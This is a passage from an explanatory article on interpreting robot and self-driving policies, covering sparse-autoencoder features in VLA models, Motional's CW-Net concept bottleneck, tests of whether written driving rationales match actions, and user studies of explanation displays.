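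Swann and colleagues also steered π0.5 by adding a feature's direction to its activations throughout a rollout. They had labeled feature 128 "pre-grasp alignment" because it was active when the hand was above an object. When they strengthened it, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening feature 1902, which they had labeled "transport", made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. These effects fit the labels and appeared in three tasks for each feature. But many other features with equally clear labels had weak or unpredictable effects.

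### From a changed movement to a reason

If an engineer removes a feature labeled "reach for soup" and the robot's arm no longer takes the soup, the result shows that the change affected the arm. To conclude that the arm took the soup because of that feature, the engineer also has to rule out that any disturbance of that size would have stopped the arm too, and check that the label describes the feature correctly.

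Jin and colleagues found that weakening one feature in the last layer of π0.5's action expert reduced the success rate from 99% to 77%. An equally large change along a direction in which the activations vary strongly, found without an SAE, reduced it to 79.5%, and one along a direction chosen from a set of random directions reduced it to 89%. Much of the drop therefore wasn't specific to the feature.

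The effects weren't specific to a task either. Changing features chosen for an event in one long task reduced success about equally in that task and in a different one, by 24.0 and 26.9 percentage points in π0.5 and by 17.8 and 17.3 in OpenVLA. A feature needed for every grasp can't explain why the arm grasped the soup instead of the milk.

A feature can influence a robot's behavior even if removing it alone changes little, because other features may substitute for it. Similarly, a car whose camera and lidar can each trigger the brakes can still brake when one of them is disabled. Removing one feature from the first layer of π0.5's image-and-text network had almost no effect, but removing 16 random features together cut the success rate in the Goal suite from 98% to 8%.

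The features found also depend on the SAE. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starts, any two shared at most two of their top five features. Yet removing top features from any one of three such SAEs cut success by 67 to 89 points. An accident report that blames "feature 980" may therefore reflect just one of several possible ways to divide up the same activations. Labeled features seem more stable. Ahmed and colleagues found that two SAEs for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83% of them.

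A label can correctly predict a movement even when strengthening the labeled feature has the opposite effect. Ahmed and colleagues held single features at 1.5 times their highest recorded level. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the labeled direction for 12 of 14 kinds of motion, while random directions had little effect. In π0.5, strengthening a feature labeled as movement along $+x$ pushed the arm the other way, reducing the share of steps along $+x$ from 36% to 6%. The label had passed its test on new episodes, so the feature did accompany movement along $+x$.

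Denoising might explain this, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test that possibility. Suppose that partway through denoising, the estimate of the movement is 0.4 and the right value is 0.5, so the correction is +0.1. If a feature represents the current estimate, strengthening it could make the network compute the correction as if the estimate were 0.6. The correction would then be −0.1, and applying it to the actual estimate of 0.4 would give 0.3. Such a feature would be high whenever the arm moves along $+x$, yet raising it would reduce that movement.

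Labels based only on which rollouts fail have a similar weakness. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features into "hallucination features" and "success features" by the outcome each is most associated with. A feature that responds to an empty gripper after a missed grasp could be labeled a hallucination feature, even though its activation would be a result of the failure.

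Ahmed and colleagues tried to explain failures with labeled features, but their method was much better at detecting failures than at identifying their type. Their monitor raises an alarm when the features depart from their usual pattern in successful rollouts, and a language model writes a short explanation from the record. In simulation with π0.5, the monitor detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. But the explanation was right about the type of failure in only about a third of the detected cases, and in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA.

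On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the explanation was right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored. Features labeled as holding the lid were sometimes briefly active when the hand had never grasped it. The lack of a feature for a fact was also poor evidence that the policy lacked that information, since probes could decode every fact on the list from the activations, including many for which no feature had kept a label.

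To better understand why the arm went for the soup, an engineer could return to the recorded moment and set the suspected feature to its level in a rollout where the arm took the milk. The policy reaches this level by itself, unlike 1.5 times the maximum. If the arm then goes for the milk, and equally large changes to other features don't have this effect, the feature probably influenced which carton the arm went for. The feature's label would still need a separate test, which is one reason some developers of driving systems instead train the planner to use concepts that people have named in advance.

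## Explaining a self-driving car through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, developers name the concepts before training, whereas engineers who study a sparse autoencoder's features have to name them afterwards. The developers list concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and label many recorded scenes with them. They train one part of the network to score each concept and another part to compute the action from those scores alone. The scores therefore determine the action, unlike a probe's readings, which don't affect it. An engineer can overwrite a score, for instance by setting "close to cyclist" to zero, and rerun the second part to see what the car would have done.

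This requires developers to do a lot of labeling and use a fixed list of concepts. If the list leaves out "wet road", the network either loses that information or encodes it under another concept's name.

Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and Motional, built a bottleneck into a planner that could already drive. They described their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in a preprint in November 2024 and in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

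### How the planner chooses a path

The original planner scores a set of candidate paths. For each path $\tau_i$ through a scene $x$, an encoder $E$ computes a list of activations $h_i$. A final layer $R$ turns them into one number, the reward, and the planner picks the path with the highest reward:

$$h_i = E(x, \tau_i), \qquad r_i = R(h_i), \qquad \tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_i} r_i$$

CW-Net replaces the final layer with a concept classifier $C$, which scores the named concepts, and adds a new reward layer $R'$ that receives only those scores:

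$$c_i = C(h_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which describes the *Nature* version, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several concept labels. They also designed CW-Net to imitate the existing planner's decisions so the car wouldn't drive worse.

A made-up example shows how to read such a planner. Suppose the reward layer adds up three concept scores with weights of −4, −5 and −1, and the car has two candidate paths:

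| | Weight | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approaching stopped vehicle" | −4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Close to cyclist" | −5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Moving slowly" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | −4.1 | −2.3 |

The car brakes because braking has the higher reward, −2.3. To find out why that reward is higher, an engineer has to compare the columns. "Approaching stopped vehicle" favors braking by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, "moving slowly" counts against it by 1, and "close to cyclist" makes no difference because its score is the same for both paths.

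If a cyclist raised that score to 0.9 for both paths, a dashboard would show a cyclist and a braking car, although the cyclist had no effect on the choice. A dashboard with only the chosen path's scores would show a score of only 0.2 for the concept that decided the choice. In a more complicated reward layer, a concept with the same score for every path could still affect the choice by changing the effect of other concepts. With either kind of reward layer, the engineer also needs the scores of the rejected paths.

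### How well it drives and how well it names things

In his account of the *Nature* version, Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners. This is good evidence that a bottleneck need not make a planner much worse. But two planners with the same average performance can still choose differently in particular scenes, including the rare ones that lead to accidents. If a company kept the original planner on the road and ran CW-Net beside it, the dashboard would explain CW-Net's choices, which would usually match those of the planner driving the car.

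The system identifies concepts much less reliably than it drives. In the preprint, its concept classification had a mean accuracy of 54%, with a precision of 23% (the share of detections that are right) and a recall of 77% (the share of real cases that are detected).

Suppose a single concept, "close to cyclist", had exactly these figures. In 100 moments when a cyclist was close, the classifier would detect 77. It would also raise about 258 false alarms. An accuracy of 54% would then imply about 611 moments in all. Since a cyclist would be close in only 100 of them, a classifier that always answered "not close" would be right 84% of the time. The published figures are averages, and individual concepts can be much better or worse. MIT News credits the large dataset with making the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings, but a supervisor would want to see that accuracy for each concept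 on the dashboard.

A false detection can still be part of a correct explanation of what the car did. If the planner detects a stopped vehicle on an empty road and brakes for it, a dashboard that shows the stopped vehicle correctly explains the braking, even though no vehicle is there. Engineers looking for faults benefit most from seeing this kind of error.

### Cases from the test track

The team installed CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. Tomov says they used an earlier, experimental planner, which drove competitively but had notable gaps.

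In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's theory, because the car still stopped, which showed that the cone wasn't necessary. This only indirectly supports the phantom vehicle explanation, since the car might have stopped for a third reason. The bottleneck allows a more direct test. An engineer can lower the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" in the recorded scene and see whether the planner now plans to drive on. Running the original planner on the same recording would then show whether it makes the same error or the new classifier introduced it.

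In another case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner hadn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and emergency braking stopped the car when it got too close to the cyclist. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

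The two accounts differ slightly on what went wrong. MIT News describes a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car as a whole did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on that detection. Both accounts could be true if the car's other software detected the cyclist but the planner's concepts did not reflect it.

An unlit "close to cyclist" lamp could not have been conclusive on its own, because at the preprint's average recall the classifier misses nearly a quarter of real cases. The display gave the team a reason to run follow-up analyses, which provided stronger evidence by showing that the backup system had braked the car.

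For the preprint's remaining case, which involved parked vehicles, Kenny and colleagues used a different version of the network. Its concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner, and the concept scores did not feed into the reward. The display was therefore a probe, and the claim that the concepts determine the driving doesn't apply here.

A few episodes with a safety driver can show that a display is sometimes useful, but not how often. The team therefore also ran online studies with non-experts, using real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. The preprint's study had 120 participants. MIT News reports that the explanations made people significantly better at predicting what the car would do. This is evidence that people learned something from the display, but not that the display was faithful.

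### How far the claim of causal faithfulness holds

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful and writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". Kenny's wording in MIT News is more careful: the design provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". The full argument would run like this:

1. The reward layer receives nothing except the concept scores.
2. Each score means what its name says.
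3. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

Therefore, the named concepts explain what the car did.

In every version except the parallel one, the architecture prevents images of the road from bypassing the concept scores to reach the reward layer. For a given set of candidate paths, identical concept scores therefore always produce the same choice. This is an advantage over a heatmap, which needs masking tests to show that it has any connection with the decision.

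The names of the scores don't affect how the car drives, because the reward layer receives only the numbers. If someone swapped the labels "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle" on the dashboard, the car would drive exactly as before. Only training links a score to its name, and the classifier's precision of 23% in the preprint suggests that the link was weak.

Even a classifier that usually gets its labels right could pass extra information through the scores. Suppose the made-up planner is on an empty road. Keeping speed has scores of 0, 0.1 and 0, for a reward of −0.5. Braking has scores of 0, 0.1 and 1, for a reward of −1.5, so the car keeps going. Now suppose the original planner had learned to brake on wet roads, and training pushes the concept scores to reproduce its choices. With no concept for wet roads, the classifier could raise the "close to cyclist" score for keeping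 speed from 0.1 to 0.4. The reward for keeping speed would fall to −2.0, and the car would brake. If the dashboard lit a lamp only for scores above 0.5, the cyclist lamp would stay off, and nobody could tell from the dashboard that the car braked because the road was wet.

Researchers call this leakage. It is a risk of concept bottlenecks in general, and the example doesn't show that it happened in CW-Net. One check would be to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer. If the car then drives much worse, the fractions carried information that the concept names don't describe.

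The names also don't show why the classifier detected a concept. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data, which is plausible, but a lamp labeled "approaching stopped vehicle" would look the same whether the cause was a shadow, a familiar stretch of track or a faulty lidar return. Engineers could use the earlier methods to explain the concept score. They might hide parts of the scene until the phantom vehicle disappears from the scores. The result would be easier to interpret than a heatmap of the whole driving decision.

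Tomov's sentence is true of the path the planner chooses but false of the path the car follows, since the backup system did the braking in Motional's own cyclist case. A dashboard could fix this with little extra work by showing which system is in control, because the backup system's log would record when it intervened.

The narrower claim that CW-Net's concept scores determine which candidate path its planner prefers still holds, and it is still valuable. The researchers present the method as unfinished, and MIT News lists more concepts and other training and design techniques as future work. More concepts would make the network less likely to pass information under the wrong name, though each concept needs its own labels.

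### Rationales in ordinary sentences

Tomov contrasts CW-Net with explanations in natural language, which people can understand but may not be accurate. Motional is also interested in written reasoning, and six days after the *Nature* paper it released nuReasoning, a driving dataset built around reasoning and rare situations (Motional, 2026). Natural language is appealing because it can mention a wet road or a fallen tree without anyone having listed it as a concept.

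*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers distinguish between language used in training, language used for planning on the road and language that explains an action afterwards. In *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023), Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues use language only to explain actions afterwards. They trained a simulated car, took 250 frames from its drives and wrote an answer for each of five maneuvers, such as "Because the road is bending to the left." They then trained a separate model to answer questions about new frames. The question already states what the car did ("Why is the car turning to the left?"), and the model never receives the driving network's activations. If a software fault made the car turn left on a left-hand bend, the model would still answer that the road was bending to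 the left.

In newer driving VLA models, the text comes first. The model writes a rationale $c$ from its inputs $x$, which include camera images and the car's recent motion, and then computes the path $a$ from both:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

The rationale can therefore influence the driving. But $x$ also appears in the second formula, so the network can bypass its own text, unlike CW-Net's reward layer, which must go through the concepts. Researchers have to measure how much a driving model relies on its text, and the results vary a great deal.

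Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded scenes with written reasoning. GPT-4.1 had produced that reasoning after receiving the human driver's future path, with the task of explaining it. The training texts were therefore explanations after the fact, although human reviewers rejected only 2 of the roughly 5,000 they checked. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the input and output:

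| Version of the driving model | Closed-loop score at 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Writes reasoning | 92.38 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.60 |
| Trained without reasoning or camera images | 92.54 |
| Writes reasoning, trained without motion and navigation data | 79.19 |
| Writes reasoning, contradictory decision swapped in | 92.17 |
| Writes reasoning, contradictory images swapped in | 92.27 |

A model without a camera scored as well as one that generated a full description of the traffic. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so its recent motion is enough for a high score. The result therefore partly reflects a weakness in the test. The score can also stay the same when the car's path changes.

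In another experiment, the researchers compared the text with the path directly by mirroring the sideways part of the car's recent motion and leaving the images unchanged. The planned maneuver switched to the opposite side, but the text still gave correct reasons for the original maneuver. In the model they inspected by hand, the text contradicted the plan in every sample.

### Editing the rationale to see whether the path follows

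Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four released models without retraining them. They kept the scene the same, edited the model's own rationale and measured how far the path moved. Any edit might disturb a model a little, even one that preserves the meaning, so they subtracted the shift $d$ caused by a paraphrase:

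$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

The table gives the average shift along the whole path. In the last column, the researchers blanked the camera images instead, for comparison.

| Shift in meters | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Camera blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
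| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA react more when their text is removed than when its meaning changes. Rewriting ORION's decision to its opposite had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 reacts to meaning, but its largest shift is only about a fifth of the shift from blanking the camera. This is a demanding comparison, because losing all camera images is a much bigger problem for a car than one wrong sentence. ORION's figures come from a different dataset than the others.

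Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited rationale matches the path. For scenes in which the rationale described a move to the left or right, they recorded the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path ended on the described side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what would be expected by chance.

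AutoVLA's path matches its text but depends little on what the text means. The other model responds to the meaning of its text, but often ends up on the opposite side from the one the text gives. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine the direction of both its text and its path. A passenger could still use AutoVLA's text to predict a turn, but an engineer who tried to change the turn by correcting the text would probably fail.

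The low figure for Alpamayo-1.5 should be read with some caution because the test uses only the path's endpoint, and the model's rationales include small maneuvers such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". A car that moves right around a truck and returns to its lane may end up on either side, as may a car on a curved road. But this doesn't explain one example, in which the researchers edited the images to remove the object named in the rationale. The rationale changed from nudging right to nudging left, and the path stayed about the same. Across the tested scenes, the new rationales never cited the removed object.

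*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in a driving simulator. ORION's text matched its speed changes more often than the Alpamayo models' text matched theirs. The researchers then took a rationale that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 meters on average. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% and 0.43 meters). Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 meters, so the text influenced the car, but not through the meaning a reader would take from it.

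On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead into Alpamayo-1.5 made the vehicle travel 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds. Text about a pedestrian had a similar effect. As a control, the researchers removed the model's own text and put it back by the same procedure, and the predicted path did not change. The simulator was unlike the real roads on which the model was trained, so the model may have relied on the images less than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits. They also report that the text's influence depends on how visible an obstacle is.

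The effects were three to five times weaker in the older Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's extra reinforcement learning, which aimed to align text and action. But they say the newer model also has a stronger base network and more training data, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference.

A rationale can also name something that is present but irrelevant to the driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) sorts everything visible in a scene by its effect on the car. A green light is active if the car proceeds because of it. A pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk is dormant, because they don't affect the car yet but could by stepping forward. A van parked out of the way is a distractor. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about these roles correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered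 better did not plan better paths for altered scenes, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have shown up. Similarly, "close to cyclist" on CW-Net's dashboard may be true while the cyclist is dormant.

### Training models to act on what they write

If the text is often a side product, developers can try to train the connection. Foutter and colleagues start from an ideal in which the path depends only on the last step of the written reasoning, such as "turn right", and each step depends only on the one before. With observations $o$, written steps $z_1$ to $z_K$ and path $a$:

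$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\;p(a \mid z_K)$$

This is a concept bottleneck made of sentences, which the researchers encouraged through training rather than building it into the network. They trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to check whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the stated maneuver and the path fit what came before, then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. By their measure, faithfulness was 4% higher than with training that only aligned text and action, and 18% higher than with training on path error alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model to rare changes in artificially edited scenes.

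The paper proves that a faithful model would always pass these checks if the checker were perfect, but a model that passes may still bypass its own text.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) changes the training texts instead. It records the constraints, safety checks and scores that led a rule-based planner to each path, and turns them into sentences. Unlike the GPT-4.1 explanations, these sentences give the actual reasons for the paths in the training data. But those reasons are the planner's, and a driving model that learns to reproduce both the sentences and the paths could still learn them separately. Engineers would have to edit the model's text and check whether the car's path changes to match.

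## What people learn from the displays

A driver can misread a dashboard even if the concepts it shows determine the car's path, so researchers have to test displays on people as well as on networks. For safety, it makes sense to define understanding as the ability to predict the robot's next action, spot a wrong reason, or intervene in time. Suppose a supervisor has a display for the arm that picks up soup instead of milk. If she understands the arm, she can predict which carton it will take after someone swaps them. She may notice that it is reaching for a familiar location and ignoring her instruction, and she can press the stop button before the gripper closes.

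A display can make people feel better informed and trust the robot more, meaning they are more willing to rely on it, without helping them predict what it will do. More trust is only an improvement if the robot deserves it. People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers were safer when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but preferred to be told only why.

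### Predicting what a network will do

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an early controlled test of heatmaps. In the study, 64 people predicted whether an image classifier would recognize a cat or a horse in 14 new photos. For each new photo, everyone could study 12 similar ones along with the classifier's results, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 examples. Nobody saw a heatmap for the new photo, so participants had to work out a rule from the examples and apply it.

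Participants predicted the classifier's output correctly 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without. Over 14 photos, that is 8.5 correct answers instead of 7.7, and guessing would give about 7. The heatmaps did help participants name features that the classifier responded to, but knowing where a network responds is often not enough to predict its output. For example, one heatmap marked the rails under a train. Nobody could tell from that heatmap alone whether the classifier would also report a train on empty rails, or miss a train whose rails were out of view.

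Heatmaps can do better at exposing a single, simple fault, although a robot's faults are rarely so easy to see in one picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing the heatmaps, participants rightly trusted the classifier less.

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found that they sometimes helped, but often made no difference or made people perform worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output, than when people had to judge the image with the AI's help. Heatmaps usually helped with tasks about the AI only when the AI was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the AI was right, which is when a supervisor needs help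 least.

Müller's review found that the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. It also found that automated scores of heatmap quality typically don't match the results of user studies, so a heatmap that passes masking and insertion tests may still be useless to a supervisor. The review excluded videos and animations, so its results may not apply to people watching a robot move.

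### Highlighted obstacles in virtual reality

*Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested a display on people who watched a simulated robot drive around furniture. The robot's network received lidar distances in 15 directions and the position of the goal, and output a forward speed and a turning speed. For each direction, a program computed the gradient of the forward speed with respect to the measured distance, took its absolute value, and rescaled the results to scores from 0 to 1. It then gave each obstacle the highest score among the lidar rays that hit it and outlined it in white, with thicker lines for higher scores. A separate display drew the lidar rays, which turned red where they hit something.

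Each of the 24 participants tried four versions: outlines, rays, both and neither. In each of the 12 scenes per version, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. The display stayed on for one more second, and the participants then ranked five obstacles by their importance to the robot. The researchers compared this ranking with the computed scores using Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of obstacles and counts how many the participant put in the right order ($C$) and the wrong order ($D$):

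$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

When participants ranked the five obstacles, their average Kendall's tau with the correct order was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without. If there were no ties, they ordered about 7.6 of the ten possible pairs correctly with outlines and 7.1 without. The lidar rays made no significant difference.

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that the outlines improved people's objective understanding of the robot's decisions. But the "correct" ranking came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so the task tested how well people could read the display. Even with the answers on screen, participants got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Some differences in thickness were probably too small to see. Participants without any display also did fairly well, perhaps by assuming that the nearest obstacle, or one directly ahead, mattered most.

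In the questionnaires, participants rated their ability to perceive, understand and predict the robot's behavior on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 4.6 without a display, 5.5 with outlines, 5.5 with rays and 5.6 with both. The rays made people feel as well informed as the outlines did but didn't improve the rankings. Neither display significantly changed ratings of trust.

The outlines show only what influences the robot's forward speed, so an obstacle that made it swerve could have a thin outline. Because of the rescaling, even the thickest outline may mark a weak influence. A stronger test would ask participants to point to where the robot will be two seconds later, or to say whether it would speed up if one obstacle disappeared. In a simulation, researchers could then continue the scene to check the answers.

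### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman and colleagues tested how people respond when a self-driving car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. Their 232 participants each watched nine short simulated driving scenes, each in three versions. The driving was identical in all three, but the car gave different explanations on the dashboard and aloud. In one scene, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason (a cyclist), and the third also gave the wrong action (merging right).

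| Average result | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving itself, which surprised the researchers because the driving was the same. Confidence fell about half a point further when the action described in the explanation would have caused a crash.

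This reaction may be reasonable, depending on how the car produces its explanations. If the explanations come from the scores that determine the car's path, as in CW-Net, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may soon make a driving error too. If a separate model writes them afterwards, as in the system of Atakishiyev and colleagues, the mistake is only weak evidence about how the car drives. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of car they are in.

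The answers about reliance are preferences people stated after watching videos, and people might behave differently in a moving car. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before. The only significant change was that they felt they understood less well why such cars make the decisions they do.

The car always drove properly, so the experiment could not measure overreliance, or relying on a system when it is wrong. Measuring that would require combining good explanations with bad driving. The explanations were also easy to check, since anyone could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. They report conflicting evidence on whether explanations reduce or increase overreliance. Müller's review also includes studies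 in which people shown heatmaps uncritically accepted wrong outputs.

Average performance can hide overreliance. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 grasps, of which 90 are correct. Without a display, she stops 9 of the correct grasps and lets 4 of the 10 wrong ones through, so she makes 87 right decisions. With a display that makes her more trusting, she stops only 2 correct grasps but lets 7 wrong ones through. She now makes 91 right decisions but misses nearly twice as many wrong grasps. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

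### Failures the car doesn't announce

In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 people in a driving simulator had to notice by themselves that a partly automated car had missed a hazard. They used a display that appeared to float over the road. One group saw boxes around the objects the car detected, another saw a green line for the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove at night.

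Each driver met six failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alarm. Drivers with a display could notice that the pedestrian had no box, that the green line ran through the pedestrian, or both. A missing box is an awkward warning because drivers have to compare the road with the display to notice it.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, where the average rating was 5.2. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered these ratings by 0.45 points, perhaps because the view became too crowded. The path raised trust by 15.5 points alone and by 20.8 points with the boxes, compared with an average of 45.7. Drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed, so the displays that showed its intentions increased trust in a system that had just missed a hazard.

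None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which the displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers. This fits the idea that a display helps by improving awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, and those who had reacted in time might have given higher ratings because they knew they had succeeded, a problem Wang and colleagues acknowledge. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could also have been too small to detect a real direct benefit, and they cite earlier work in which a projected path did improve reactions to such failures.

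Drivers took over in about 85% of the recorded events, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. They had 0.6 seconds less at night, and about a second more when the hazard was clearly visible from the start. The simulator counted a takeover whenever the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the scene. A "successful" takeover therefore means that the driver reacted before the collision, and some of these reactions would have come too late to prevent one.

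### The questions people ask

These experiments test answers that researchers chose to give, but two studies from 2025 collected people's own questions. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) had 100 people watch videos or read reports of household robots at work, and gathered 1,893 questions. The largest share, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done. Questions about why it did something made up 9.8% and had the second-lowest average importance rating of 12 categories, 3.58 out of 5. Questions about potential problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", were rarer but had the highest average rating, 4.01.

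A display that answered every question about why the robot did something, how it knew something and how it decided would cover only about 22% of the questions in the collection. However, most of the robots in the study were doing their jobs properly, and people probably ask for reasons more often after a mistake.

The other collection supports this. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people videos from inside cars, including crashes and near-crashes, and told them that the cars were driving themselves. A hidden researcher posed as the car and answered their questions. Of more than 300 questions, 18.5% were attempts to diagnose what had happened and another 18.5% challenged the car's decisions. Almost a quarter were attempts to rebuild trust, such as questions about damage or how the car would get out of the snow.

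A picture of internal processing can answer only some of these questions:

| Question to a robot or car | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| "Did you see the other car try to merge?" | A display of detected objects |
| "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" | Heatmaps for many dishes, checked by masking |
| "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | A plan |
| "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" | The rule for when to ask, if there is one |
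| "Could you have pulled into the right lane instead of the center lane?" | A comparison with the rejected path |
| "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | Tests in which the robot drops clothing |
| "Was anyone hurt?" | Someone looking outside |

Some robots lack what the right-hand column requires. A VLA model may have no rule about asking first, only a tendency learned from its training examples. If someone asks about the dishes, π0.5's written subtask may give the next step but not a plan for the evening. A language model could still answer either question fluently, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it may make up the answer if it has no access to the robot's records.

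A heatmap describes one decision, which limits its use for predicting others. Weber and Wermter (2020) pointed out in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* that explaining one decision doesn't guarantee a similar decision in a similar situation. They also considered how the humanoid robot NICO could explain to a partner why it had grasped the wrong object. It could repeat the words that had influenced it most, which would help if it had misunderstood the command. If it had misidentified the object, it would have only a map of important pixels, which is hard to describe in speech.

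### Who has time to use a display

An engineer can spend a day studying one second of driving. She has the recorded inputs, knows which programs were running and can rerun the decision with a pedestrian removed. In the survey by Wachowiak and colleagues, people with more robot experience asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions, while novices asked more about what it had done and the state of the house.

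A safety driver may know the car almost as well but may have only a second or two to brake, which is too little time to interpret a heatmap. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that even boxes and lines can compete for attention. Detailed displays are probably more useful between trips, when drivers could study recordings to learn where the car tends to miss things, much as Motional's driver became more cautious around a cyclist after CW-Net's display revealed a gap in the planner.

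Passengers often have time but no controls, and few know how the car works. Those in the study by Molaei and colleagues treated the car as a single mind rather than a series of programs. In a second experiment with 83 people, the researchers compared ways of explaining crashes and near-crashes. Participants who could only ask questions scored a median of 58 on a test about the events, compared with 57 for those who got no explanation. A written account raised the median to 65, and letting participants ask questions as well raised it no further. People are unlikely to ask about something they don't know they missed. The accounts were based on experts' descriptions of the videos, so participants learned what had happened on the road but nothing about a network's internal processing.

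Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, argues that passengers' needs depend on who they are, what they want from the trip and the conditions outside, and that most designs don't account for this.

Bystanders have the least information. A pedestrian at a crosswalk can't see the dashboard, has had no training and needs to know within a second or two whether the car will stop. A light on the hood that meant "pedestrian detected" could be dangerous, because the car may detect a person and still not plan to avoid them. A light tied to the brakes would be safer, because the pedestrian mainly needs to know what the car is doing.

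## Visualizations as safety evidence

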